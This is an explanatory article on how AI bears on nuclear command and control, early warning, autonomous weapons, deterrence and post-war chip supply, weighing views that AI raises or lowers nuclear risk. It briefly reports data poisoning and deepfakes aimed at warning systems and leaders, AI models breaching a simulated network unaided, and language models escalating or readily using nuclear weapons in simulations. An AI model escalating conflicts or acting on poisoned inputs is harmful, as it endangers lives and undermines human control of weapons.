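# Artificial intelligence and nuclear risk: command and control, autonomous weapons, and chips and data after a nuclear war

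## Nuclear command, artificial intelligence and the two directions of influence

A nuclear-armed state's command and control system consists of the people, sensors, procedures and links it uses to detect an attack, decide whether to use its nuclear weapons, and send or withhold the order. The system is called NC3 when the term includes communications. Engineers have automated parts of these systems since the 1950s. Newer kinds of artificial intelligence (AI), which learn from data instead of following programmed rules, would let militaries automate more, and specialists disagree about whether this would make nuclear war more or less likely. A smaller literature covers the effect of nuclear war on AI. A nuclear war that people survived would change how AI develops afterwards, and some researchers regard advanced AI as at least as great a danger as nuclear weapons.

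### From alert to order

The United States publishes more about its nuclear command system than other nuclear states do, so outsiders can follow only the American chain step by step. Hays (2026) describes most of it in *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists.

Infrared satellites normally provide the first alert by detecting the plume of a rising missile. Large ground radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain cover the short routes over the Arctic and can confirm the missile's track. The US requires confirmation from independent sensors so that a satellite fault or an attempt to deceive the satellites does not by itself produce a warning. Operators then have to judge whether the signal is a missile and, if so, where it is heading.

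If the signal holds up, officers hold a series of secure conferences. In an early one, they assess the warning data. If the evidence grows stronger, a missile attack conference follows, in which the president joins the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the head of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for nuclear forces. According to the Congressional Research Service (2020), the research arm of the US Congress, these advisers assess the possible attack for the president, and the STRATCOM commander explains the options for retaliation. The president alone decides. A military aide stays close by with a briefcase of war plans and communications equipment, and the president proves his or her identity with codes on a card.

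The Pentagon's command centre, working with STRATCOM, turns the choice into an emergency action message, a short encrypted order sent by radio, by satellite and, for submarines, at very low frequencies that penetrate seawater. Crews check the message against sealed codes they already hold. Two people have to act together, and most US weapons also carry electronic locks that need an authorised code.

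The system is less orderly than that sequence suggests. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, counts more than 100 in the Air Force alone, plus many more non-nuclear networks that feed into them.

Hays puts the warning of an intercontinental attack at as little as 15 to 30 minutes, and at only minutes for missiles launched from a submarine or from within the region. If the aim is to fire before the warheads land, the assessment, the conferences, the president's decision, the message and the crews' checks must all fit within that time. The president therefore has less time to decide than the 15 to 30 minutes people often quote. A leader who does not intend to fire before impact faces no such deadline, and in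 a slowly building crisis, as Shanahan notes, leaders may have days or weeks.

### Retaliation and the pressure of time

Nuclear deterrence rests on a threat to retaliate, which is credible only if enough weapons would survive a nuclear attack. Strategists call the ability to retaliate after such an attack a second-strike capability. Submarines at sea provide it most reliably because an enemy cannot easily find them, and mobile launchers on land work on the same principle. The command system must survive too, so the US keeps airborne command posts whose crews can pass on orders, and even launch land-based missiles, after the ground centres are destroyed. The senior officer aboard may then direct nuclear operations under classified procedures. This comes close to pre-delegation, in which leaders authorise subordinates, or a machine, in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions.

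Missiles in fixed silos have a different problem, since the enemy knows where they are. One answer is launch on warning, in which a state fires its missiles after it detects an attack but before the attack lands, so that the incoming warheads hit empty silos. A false warning could therefore lead a state to launch intercontinental missiles that it cannot recall, and warning systems have raised false alarms before. The US has plans to launch on warning, to wait until the first detonations, and to ride out the whole attack before responding. Hays reports that the US deliberately leaves adversaries unsure which it would choose.

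A government has less need for launch on warning when it trusts its second strike. If it is sure that its submarines and chain of command will survive an attack, it can doubt an alert and wait; otherwise, it has far more reason to act on the alert. AI can therefore affect the decision to launch even when it is not part of the warning system. Shanahan argues that software able to track submarines and mobile launchers reliably would erode a state's confidence in its ability to retaliate, and therefore its willingness to wait.

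### Three technologies that share a name

A good part of the confusion in this subject comes from the word AI, which covers software with very little in common.

The oldest kind is automation by written rules. A programmer states the conditions in advance (a heat source this bright, moving along this path), and the same input always produces the same output. In the 1950s the American air defence network SAGE used large computers to process radar data. By the 1970s, Hays writes, warning satellites relied on automatic recognition of infrared signatures to tell missile plumes from background clutter. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, report that missile warning still depends on rule-based software, with human operators validating the result. Nuclear planners have historically favoured such software because they can trace how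 it reached an answer. It fits most naturally at the sensor end of the chain, but it can also be used near the launch end. The best-known example is the Soviet system Perimeter, which engineers designed to get launch orders through after an attack had destroyed the leadership.

Machine learning replaces the written rule with a statistical fit. Engineers feed a program many examples, and training adjusts its internal numbers until it sorts them correctly. The program can then assign a new signal to a class, often with a confidence score. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that in 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that estimates whether an object is a missile from its speed, shape and altitude, so that operators have fewer false tracks to deal with. It also describes using machine learning to compare the infrared signature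 of a suspected launch with signatures on file, and to spot a faulty sensor from its odd readings. All three uses fall between the sensor and the assessment. A learned classifier may well outperform any rule a person could write, but engineers find its answers harder to explain. They can train it on test launches, but they have no recording of a real massed attack.

A language model is an AI system that developers train on large amounts of text. It can answer questions, give advice, and act as an agent, working through a task in many steps. It would fit further along the chain, in what militaries call decision support, which is software that gathers, ranks or interprets information or proposes options while a person decides. Hays imagines tools that draw on both databases and raw intelligence to model paths of escalation and simulate an adversary's reactions in close to real time. Their output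 would be harder to check than a classifier's. An operator can compare a classifier's label with the radar, but an adviser who gets three fluent paragraphs on what the other side intends has nothing so simple to compare them with, and perhaps ten minutes to check them.

Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, worries most about language models used outside the nuclear system. An analyst elsewhere in government might use one to help write an assessment that other assessments then build on, and the result might reach a president whose advisers don't know that a model wrote part of it. In 2025 Shanahan judged even the leading models too brittle and opaque for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions, and he wanted officials to disclose any use of them in such analysis.

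### What is publicly known of present use

Agahi wrote in November 2026 that existing US early-warning systems are semi-automated and still rely on human operators to interpret incoming data. More advanced software is being introduced alongside them. According to Mishra and Reiner, NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that warns of air and missile attack, has a tool called Pathfinder that combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture. Previously, the data stayed in separate systems and nobody saw all of it together.

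In *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit calls for proposals, due in September 2026, for software that would fuse live video, satellite imagery, radar and classified reports on missile and space threats. Results should reach a screen within five seconds of the data's arrival, ideally within two, and flow directly into automated command-and-control systems. Bidders may offer alerts for fully automated workflows as well as for ones that include an analyst. The call does not mention nuclear forces, but a nuclear warning centre needs much the same fast, fused picture of missile threats, and Agahi discusses the project as part of the future of early warning.

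AI agents are also moving into ordinary targeting. In June, Tucker (2026) covered one such project in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*.

American officials have become more open about wanting AI in the nuclear system. The Nuclear Posture Review of 2018 did not mention it directly, Mishra and Reiner note. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, told the Senate that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making", and spoke of working towards adopting it in the nuclear systems architecture. He also promised a human in the loop for every action critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons, meaning that a person must approve the action before a machine carries it out. The protection this gives depends on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and miss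 problems it has not flagged.

Shanahan wrote six months later that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. This is hard to reconcile with Cotton's testimony. Part of the conflict is about definitions. Mishra and Reiner count rule-based warning software as AI, and by that definition AI has been in nuclear command for decades. The US openly intends to use machine learning in its nuclear systems, but there is no public evidence of a learned classifier or a language model at the points where the president decides or the order is sent. Even this narrower claim calls for some caution, because the rules for certifying NC3 systems are classified.

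There is little public evidence about Russia and China. Neither government publishes anything like STRATCOM's yearly statement to Congress, and Shanahan's finding of no evidence covers both countries. Russia inherited Perimeter, which uses older, rule-based automation. The Pentagon has reported for some years that China is building the satellites and radars it would need to launch on warning. Software that classifies sensor data would suit such a system, but this is a guess based on the system's purpose, and nobody outside China has shown that such software is in use. Shanahan adds that some unnamed nuclear states separate their nuclear and conventional military networks less clearly than the US does. In those states, AI bought for conventional forces could come to influence nuclear decisions without the government announcing it or clearly deciding to allow it.

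### Autonomous weapons, chips and existential risk

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. One example is a loitering munition that circles over an area and dives on any radar that switches on. A drone whose pilot picks each target over a video link is not an autonomous weapon, however advanced its software. Neither is an ordinary ballistic missile, because people choose its target before launch. Commanders want autonomous weapons where radio links fail or soldiers are scarce, and a nuclear war would cause both problems.

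Developers train the leading AI models on many thousands of specialised chips, which run together for weeks or months in data centres that can draw as much power as a city. The computing power available to train and run AI is usually called compute. The chips are made in semiconductor fabrication plants, or fabs. Only a handful of companies can make the most advanced chips, and Taiwan produces the largest share. A fab takes years and many billions of dollars to build, and it needs machines, chemicals and experienced engineers from several countries. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the lithography machines that print the finest patterns. Copies of a trained model could survive a war on a disk in a cellar, but the means to train its successor would be much easier to lose.

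An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. A war that killed hundreds of millions of people might not be existential if the survivors rebuilt, but it could still be an existential risk factor, meaning something that raises existential risk without being the final cause. Its size is the difference between the total risk with it and without it. If, to use invented numbers, the chance of an existential catastrophe this century is 10 per cent without a nuclear war and 14 per cent with one, the war adds four percentage points, whether through famine, tyranny or AI that frightened governments build carelessly. If the chance of such a war is one in ten, preventing it for certain would lower the total risk by 0.4 percentage points.

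### The two directions

The first direction of influence is the effect of AI on the risk of nuclear war. Software used in nuclear command and control could make warnings more or less accurate, give leaders extra minutes or make them think they have no time, and influence the advice they hear. Outside command and control, it could expose the forces a state relies on for a second strike. Researchers have to estimate the change in the probability of a war that has not happened from past accidents, experiments on how people use machines, and simulated crises.

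The other line runs from nuclear war to AI and assumes the war has taken place. The destruction of fabs, data centres and skilled teams would slow the technology. Surviving governments might want autonomous weapons badly and trust each other too little to agree on limits, or the shock might make them more careful with dangerous machines. It is unclear whether delay would help. It could give people longer to learn how to make AI safe, or it could only mean that a poorer and more suspicious world builds it later. A lot depends on which war is fought, since an exchange between India and Pakistan would leave Taiwan's fabs standing, while a war over Taiwan might destroy them.

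The two directions of influence also interact. AI in nuclear command might raise or lower the chance of a nuclear war, and any effect the war would have on AI has to be weighted by that chance.

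## The view that AI in nuclear command makes war more likely

People who hold this view mostly fear that leaders who are fully in charge will decide badly, because software has misled them or because they believe they have no time to check it. Few expect a machine to start a war on its own. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that today's systems are already dangerous because they can amplify people's cognitive blind spots and overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis. Saltini (2025), in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, accepts that cautious use could help with intelligence work, but sees "grave risks" in models that are unreliable, opaque and open to attack. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*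 (September 2026) urges every nuclear-armed state to review its safeguards, on the grounds that AI is entering nuclear systems before anyone has built the safety framework for it.

These writers describe several routes to war. Each requires a number of things to go wrong in sequence, and some sequences are much more plausible than others.

### False and misleading warnings

The most familiar fear is a false alarm. In this scenario, a learned classifier labels a harmless signal as a missile, operators accept the label, the alert moves up through the conferences, and a president with a few minutes to decide orders a launch. Saltini points out that image-recognition models sometimes confidently report objects that aren't there. They can also miss a real attack.

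No massed attack is on record, so engineers would have to train the classifier partly on synthetic data from simulations. An expert interviewed for *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), urged great care in doing this. A classifier trained on simulations learns what its designers think an attack looks like. It might pass every test they devise and still misread something they never imagined, such as an unusual rocket launch during a crisis.

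This chain is weakest in the middle, where a second kind of sensor has to confirm the warning. If a satellite classifier reports a missile that isn't there, a radar in Greenland will find nothing to track. Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at MIT who used to work for the US Joint Staff, wrote a background paper for the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). He judges the risk of an AI false alarm "likely modest" compared with the risk from the semi-automated system already in use. That seems right as long as the sensors stay independent. If engineers combine infrared and radar data in one model, a fault in the model can corrupt both, making the confirmation less reliable.

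An accurate warning can also mislead. States have largely kept intercontinental missiles for nuclear warheads, so a government that sees one coming has a fair idea of what it carries. Shaw and colleagues describe fast conventional weapons, able to hit nuclear forces, that would make that guess less reliable. Software that tracked such a missile perfectly could show a president where it was heading but not what was inside it, so better detection will not solve this problem, which AI did not create.

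### Many reports, one source

Leaders also interpret a satellite alert in light of other intelligence, and AI is entering intelligence work faster than it is entering the missile-warning system. Saltini, like Shanahan, worries about software outside the nuclear system that feeds into it.

Suppose that in a tense week a tool for monitoring conventional forces flags unusual truck movements near a missile base. An analyst uses a language model to write up the flag alongside some intercepted messages. A second agency cites the write-up, and a program that combines reports gives the result a high confidence score. The president sees four sources that agree, but three of them rest on the first. Suppose also that two independent sources each raise a false alarm one time in ten. Both will do so by chance only one time in a hundred. If the second source merely repeats the first, both will raise a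 false alarm one time in ten, but the briefing will look just as solid.

Language models make this worse because they write fluently. A long, polished briefing paper used to be a sign that several people had spent time on it. One of the NTI interviewees worried that a president would assume staff had already weighed the contents of an instantly generated paper. A leader who had never rehearsed a nuclear decision would be especially likely to rely on it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), a summary of a workshop with 30 specialists, also raises the concern that, because conventional and nuclear forces share many systems, a tool bought for one purpose can end up being used for the other as people get used to having it.

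Bad intelligence can raise alert levels and damage diplomacy, but it is hard to imagine a state launching an attack because of an intelligence summary alone, with no sign of missiles in the air. It matters more for how people interpret an ambiguous alert. An officer who has heard for a week that an attack is coming will find a faint radar track more convincing. Machine learning already does much of the first sorting of the satellite images used for American targeting, and Long says this has not produced risky results so far. He thinks it may even prevent mistakes like the one that led the US to bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999.

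### Deception and intrusion

An adversary could cause such errors on purpose. It might slip false examples into the data a model learns from (data poisoning), feed false signals to a working system, or send a leader a deepfake, a forged recording of someone the leader trusts. According to Shaw and colleagues, an attacker could want to provoke a mistaken retaliation, to make the president doubt reports of a real attack, or to make the president doubt that the forces are ready and loyal. They also cite Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, who expects AI to make planting false data easier than spotting it.

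A nuclear state gains nothing by faking an attack on its rival, since the rival may respond with a real one. A terrorist group or a third country might want that war, but it would have to get past strong defences with fewer resources. The other two aims make more sense for a government. If it were planning to strike, it would want its victim to hesitate, and even if it weren't, it might want its rival to feel weak. This could still be dangerous, because a state that distrusts its own forces has more reason to launch on warning. The attacker also needs access, which is hard to get for a missile classifier trained on secret recordings and much easier for a commercial language model trained on public text. This is another reason to worry about the intelligence tools before the sensors.

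Breaking into a network is the more direct method. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reported that two OpenAI models had compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help, although nobody was actively defending it. An intruder in a command system could alter warning data or cut communications. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that if the victim never notices the intrusion, it may enter a confrontation relying on forces that will not work, and both sides may go to war expecting to win.

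A nuclear command system is much harder to hack than a company. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, note that the weapons are not on a network, so nobody can hack them directly. They consider the systems that transmit launch orders a more plausible target.

Adversaries can also target people. "You don't have to touch a system to attack it," one NTI interviewee said. An adversary could use information from phones and social media to harass or deceive many missile crew members and their families at once. An interviewee imagined a campaign of "digital decimation", prepared over years, that would cut a state's ability to retaliate by 10 per cent or more when activated. Losing a tenth of a large arsenal would not disarm a state. The greater worry is that a government that finds an intruder in its command network during a crisis cannot easily tell spying from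 preparation for an attack, and may decide to act while it still can.

### Faster decisions on both sides

Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' 2025 workshop feared that AI in nuclear command would give leaders less time to decide. Supporters often say it will give them more, because software can assess a launch faster than people can. But if the analysis arrives sooner, everyone may come to expect the decision sooner, and a rival that sees its opponent reacting faster will speed up too. At the Federation's February 2026 roundtable, one panelist argued that delay itself helps to calm a crisis, since diplomacy through human channels is slow and encourages restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) make a related point in *Against racing to AGI*, that hotlines between capitals are little use if events move too fast for a phone call.

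AI does not make missiles fly faster, so a president who learns of a launch two minutes earlier has two more minutes to wait for radar confirmation. AI shortens decision time only if governments use its speed to plan for quicker launches, or let it speed up the conventional fighting that comes first. The argument is therefore more convincing for the days before a nuclear alert than for the last quarter of an hour. Some of the time pressure also comes from other technologies, and *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) lists hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and underwater drones among them. AI is also only one way to gain decision time, as participants heard at the 2025 workshop. A state would gain far more time by giving up launch on warning.

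Two fast systems might also react to each other. One side's software could detect bombers dispersing and recommend a higher alert. The other side's software then detects the higher alert and recommends sending submarines to sea, which the first side's software classifies as preparation for war. Each recommendation is reasonable given its input, and neither side's operators can see that they are partly responding to their own earlier moves. People would still have to approve every step, and any of them could stop and call the other side, so the escalation would continue only if officials on both sides kept approving it. They might do so on the advice of language models, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say have shown a worrying tendency to escalate in simulations.

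Beliefs about a rival's AI could do harm even if they were wrong. Workshop participants worried that states would assume a rival had connected its early-warning system directly to its missiles. Four of the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty have said that humans should control nuclear decisions, according to the Federation of American Scientists, but Saltini notes that outsiders have no simple way to verify such a promise. The belief may not lead to war, since a government that thinks retaliation is automatic ought to be more afraid of striking first. But it would also be more afraid of an accident and might disperse its own forces at the first sign of trouble, which tends to alarm the other side.

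### The NTI interviews

Militaries usually respond to these worries by promising to keep a human in the loop. Concern that this may be "necessary but insufficient" led Shaw and colleagues to interview 32 senior specialists in nuclear security and technology about the risks and opportunities.

They argue that the rule governs who decides but not what that person knows. The American president decides alone, so an enemy who can shape what the president sees and hears may not need to interfere with the weapons. Several interviewees described the president's information as an "attack surface", a computer security term for the places where an intruder can get in, and feared "good decisions based on bad information". One added that the president would have to pick quickly from options that planners had prepared. The president might not know how to adjust them, and an adversary might be able to predict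 the choice.

The study's interviews are most useful as a catalogue of plausible failures from specialists in the field. They do not measure how likely those failures are. NTI's scientific advisers had raised the concern about the human in the loop before the interviews began, and the interviewers asked people to name risks, so the interviews were likely to produce some. Shaw and colleagues write of "several" or "numerous" interviewees without giving counts, and they present the results as a range of views, not a consensus. Interviewees also frequently said that AI could make warnings more reliable. The central argument does not depend on the interviews, because a person with full authority can still act on a false report. Psychologists who study automation bias have evidence on how often people catch a machine's mistakes.

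### Making hidden weapons easier to find

AI could also make nuclear war more likely without being part of the command system. *Out of the Loop Again* defines strategic stability narrowly, as a situation in which no country has an incentive to attempt a disarming first strike. Software that could find submarines and mobile launchers in satellite images and sonar recordings might create that incentive. A country that relied on those weapons, no longer sure it could retaliate after an attack, might adopt launch on warning, or fire first in a severe enough crisis to avoid losing them.

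This worry predates the current AI models and is the subject of *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021). FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) described how the United States, China and Russia were sharply increasing investment in finding mobile missiles, and predicted that states would build more weapons to compensate. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, extends the idea to a "transparent ocean" in which submarines could no longer hide.

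Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that better intelligence and autonomous weapons both threaten deterrence. Swarms of drones might knock out command centres or nuclear weapons without obviously crossing the line into nuclear war. In June 2025, Ukrainian drones launched from trucks reportedly destroyed or damaged nuclear-capable aircraft at Russian air bases, a small-scale example of this kind of attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that even the impression that a rival has such capabilities could threaten deterrence. Each nuclear power would then have to take ambiguous signs of an attack more seriously, and would move closer to hair-trigger alert.

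*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the most detailed recent case for this view. A disarming strike has to stop the victim from launching on warning and destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and silos. The attacker must also intercept whatever survives and overcome its own leaders' reluctance to use nuclear weapons. Pimpale argues that cost, more than physics, has prevented such a strike. If a new missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the side building missiles has the advantage. If AI did most of the engineering and the interceptor's price fell to $100,000, while the lagging rival still paid $1 million for each missile, the advantage would shift to the defence. However, this example requires interceptors to become a hundred times cheaper, and Pimpale forecasts that AI could cut the cost of military hardware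 about tenfold by the mid-2030s, which would only make the two prices equal.

Finding the submarines is harder still. Radar satellites can sometimes detect the wake of a moving submarine, and lasers can reach some way below the surface in clear weather. But Pimpale acknowledges that only underwater drones could follow submarines consistently, and that drones are not yet good at operating alone. Goldstein and Salib note that churning water limits how far a usable trace of engine noise can travel.

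*Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, an interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, contains a fuller reply. Winter-Levy is a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment and Lalwani is a former White House technology official. They stress that an attacker must find every submarine at the same moment. If, for illustration, it had an independent 95 per cent chance of locating each of ten submarines, it would have only about a 60 per cent chance of finding them all (0.95 to the tenth power). A single surviving submarine can carry enough warheads to destroy dozens of cities. On land, states with mobile missiles can use decoys and tunnels, move the missiles at night, or attack the satellites that are looking for them. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon holds a similar view and thinks such countermeasures could defeat even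 a superintelligent attacker.

Countermeasures take time. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the first American Columbia-class submarine. Builders formally started it in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the navy plans to keep the class in service until late in the century. If AI sped up the science of detection, nobody could redesign the submarines at the same pace, though decoys and new patrol routes are quicker to arrange.

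Together, the replies make a fully disarming strike on the United States or Russia look very unlikely for now. A country with a few dozen launchers and no submarines at sea has more reason to worry. The replies are weaker against the argument from fear. Rendall and colleagues say that worries about a first strike could make states quicker to launch even if those worries were unjustified. This fear may have limited effect, because navies know more than outside writers about how visible their submarines are, and a nervous government can build more missiles.

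If that seemed inadequate, Goldstein and Salib write, the state could give more officers the authority to launch, in case an enemy killed the president. It could also build a "dead hand" that retaliates automatically. A weaker state could even hide a stockpile and threaten to detonate it in place, relying on the climatic effects to harm its enemy. Each of these measures would protect the threat to retaliate but make an accidental or rogue detonation more likely.

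### From an AI race to preventive war

A state might also fear a rival's AI programme as a whole, regardless of its effect on submarines. Many people expect companies to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most competent humans at every kind of intellectual work. Some of them think the first country to control AGI would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world.

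This gives the lagging country a motive for preventive war, since it expects to be helpless in a few years. The leading country can promise not to abuse its position, but nobody could hold it to that promise once it was dominant. The lagging country may therefore prefer war now, while its weapons still work, to peace. Fearon calls this a commitment problem, in which both sides would prefer a deal to a war but no deal would bind the stronger side later. The risk of war can rise well before the technology exists. If a first strike will become possible in 2035, the potential victim has a reason to act in 2034, and its rival, knowing this, has a reason to act in 2033.

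Uncertainty about AI capabilities adds to the risk of war. Rendall and colleagues observe that nobody can count AI the way analysts count planes or missiles, and that tests of what it can do are often wrong. Two governments in the same race could both believe they were winning, or both believe they were about to lose.

Rendall and colleagues are unsure whether anyone would start such a war. Leaders who have seen no evidence of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. The front-runners, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, so bombing the other's data centres would mean risking annihilation to stop something that looks harmless, and it might not end the programme. But the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and Rendall and colleagues think a state might take such a risk again, especially if its rival's systems were visibly improving themselves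 at great speed. In the meantime, the two countries could fight over Taiwan and its chip factories.

The lead might also not be decisive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that an advantage over today's AI might be overwhelming, while an advantage over a rival only slightly behind is not. Military strength may still depend on large numbers of weapons, and AI companies cannot yet stop a determined state from stealing their models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use these points to argue against racing. The points also weaken the case for preventive war, but only if the government that is behind believes them.

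Goldstein and Salib argue that the risk of war depends on whether nuclear deterrence survives AGI. If it does, the loser of the race can still protect its own territory and has little reason to risk war. It would lose influence abroad, because the winner could pick proxy fights and usually win them. If deterrence looks likely to fail, they expect governments to take the dangerous precautions described above, whoever is ahead. They do not claim to know which case is real. A government choosing between waiting and striking would not know either, and much of the evidence it needed would be inside its rival's most secret laboratories.

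## The view that the effect is small or can be made protective

There are two main replies to these fears, and some people give both. One is that no government will put AI near the launch decision, so the danger from AI is either small or lies elsewhere. The other is that AI in warning systems and command networks could prevent some of the mistakes that lead to war.

### Why leaders would keep the decision

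Peter W. Singer (2026), who writes about military technology and is not the philosopher, gives the first reply at length in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, a commentary for the online magazine AI Frontiers. He was responding to headlines about a King's College London simulation in which language models readily used nuclear weapons. He objects that such a study assumes a leader who either asks an AI for advice on a nuclear strike or has already handed it the decision. He thinks both are very unlikely under any form of government.

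Some of Singer's reasons are technical. A machine that made nuclear decisions would have to work reliably even if enemies tampered with its inputs, and engineers have found this very hard to achieve. They also couldn't train it on past nuclear wars, because no such data exist. Singer doesn't rest his case on these problems, or on the laws and joint statements against automated launch, because technology may improve and governments can ignore laws.

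Singer expects lasting political resistance to giving AI control over nuclear launch. Leaders seldom lack confidence in their own judgement, he argues, and a president who would not let an AI pick a Supreme Court nominee will not let one start a nuclear war. Voters would punish anyone who proposed it. He cites a finding that only 3 per cent of Americans think people should trust information from AI "almost all of the time". Autocrats have even less reason to share their power. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party, can authorise a launch.

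Singer adds that militaries want AI for finding and hitting moving targets and don't need it for this job. In the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, American forces struck more than 10,000 targets, while Iranian crews tried to fire hidden missiles and drones before American drones found them. Nuclear planners mostly choose large targets in advance, so fast software helps them little. This argument holds for cities and silos but much less for mobile launchers.

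Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, writes that "no serious proposal" has emerged to entrust the launch decision to a computer. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, points out that many of the frightening scenarios require militaries to act against their own habits. Militaries test their systems strictly and want them to work, and leaders dislike giving up options in a crisis.

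The political argument is convincing for a leader who is alive and in command, but weaker for one who fears dying in a surprise attack, because an automatic system would take over only after the leader had lost power anyway.

### Chinese tenders and Pentagon priorities

Singer's most concrete evidence comes from a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military. He writes that projects using AI for nuclear decisions "did not feature once". The number matches the set of documents that *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

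The Chinese military used these public notices from 2023 and 2024 to reach companies that had not worked for it before. Many of the notices offered small sums and allowed three to six months for the work. Probasco and colleagues had no classified documents, found no requests for major weapons systems, and did not count the requests by task. A government that wanted AI in its nuclear command system would be unlikely to advertise for it this way, so the lack of such requests is weak evidence that China does not want it.

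The list does include the kinds of software that worry people who expect AI to raise the risk of war. Many of the requests are for help detecting submarines from sonar data. Others are for decision-support tools that would search news and social media to forecast political tensions. Probasco and colleagues suggest that if China came to rely on such tools, the United States might have to rethink how it sends military and diplomatic signals. For example, an American president who moved a few bombers as a quiet warning would have to guess how Chinese software would classify the move.

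The best recent judgement on the Pentagon comes from Scharre and Depp's *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026). They write that AI in nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" while the department concentrates on planning, intelligence analysis, military operations and office work. Nuclear work has not stopped, however, and they give cybersecurity for NC3 as an example.

Scharre and Depp limit this to "the time being", and priorities can change. In GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*, Correll, the current head of STRATCOM, says the first country to fully harness AI for tasks including command and control will have "a profound, possibly existential advantage". Intelligence analysis is also a current Pentagon priority, and Saltini and Shanahan expect AI to influence nuclear decisions through such analysis without entering the nuclear system.

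### How people could still choose war

Singer believes AI is already making people more likely to start a nuclear war, and he describes three ways this could happen.

One is an arms race. In earlier races, a country could be well behind and still feel fairly safe. Between 1908 and 1912, Germany launched 17 large warships to Britain's 29, yet its fleet remained a threat throughout the First World War. China has deterred the United States with about 600 warheads against 3,700, or 16 per cent as many. Singer thinks no leader would accept having only 16 per cent of a rival's AI capability, because leaders believe the AI race will have only one winner. They therefore see each advance by a rival as a catastrophe, whether or not the lead is decisive.

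Leaders could also miscalculate. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, sees "a great deal of hype" about AI transforming deterrence. Singer thinks believing the hype is itself dangerous. Before 1914, many people thought that railways and fast-firing artillery favoured the attacker, and that belief hurried governments into a war in which those technologies favoured the defender. He hears similar claims about AI now. He also expects opposing military AI systems to meet for the first time in a real conflict, since no country will reveal its best software beforehand.

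Singer's own examples count against part of his earlier argument. He reports that AI-generated fakes have already misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers. If so, a leader who refuses to take advice from AI can still act on a fake that AI generated.

The last mechanism is speed. Boost-glide hypersonic missiles manoeuvre around sensors and get closer to the target before anyone detects them. Singer says they could cut decision time from 15–30 minutes to under ten, and he attributes their agility to AI-enabled guidance. But according to the Asia Research Institute's *A nuclear war started by AI sounds like sci-fiction. It isn't*, current hypersonic missiles use conventional automation, and AI is a planned addition. Singer's main arms-control proposal is to regulate these missiles, which may well be sensible, but the case for it has little to do with AI.

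### Better warnings

The second reply is that AI could lower the risk of war. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023), prepared for the US State Department, lists many ways it could do so. The research ended in February 2022, before ChatGPT existed. It drew on published work and two day-long workshops, so the list contains plausible mechanisms but no trial results. McDonnell and colleagues warn that poor training data, fading human skills or misplaced trust could make these uses backfire. Horowitz, writing four years after that research ended, still finds too little evidence to settle the question.

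The most obvious use of AI is to reduce false alarms. Technical failures have caused several, Agahi notes, so software that recognised a faulty sensor would address a known problem. A classifier that separates missiles from harmless objects could also help, but only if it is better at telling them apart. Operators can always reduce false alarms by ignoring more doubtful signals, but they are then more likely to miss a real attack. Engineers could measure both kinds of error on test flights and space launches, though not on a massed attack. There is no public trial of this kind, and Agahi qualifies the benefits of Northrop Grumman's missile-tracking software with "if successful".

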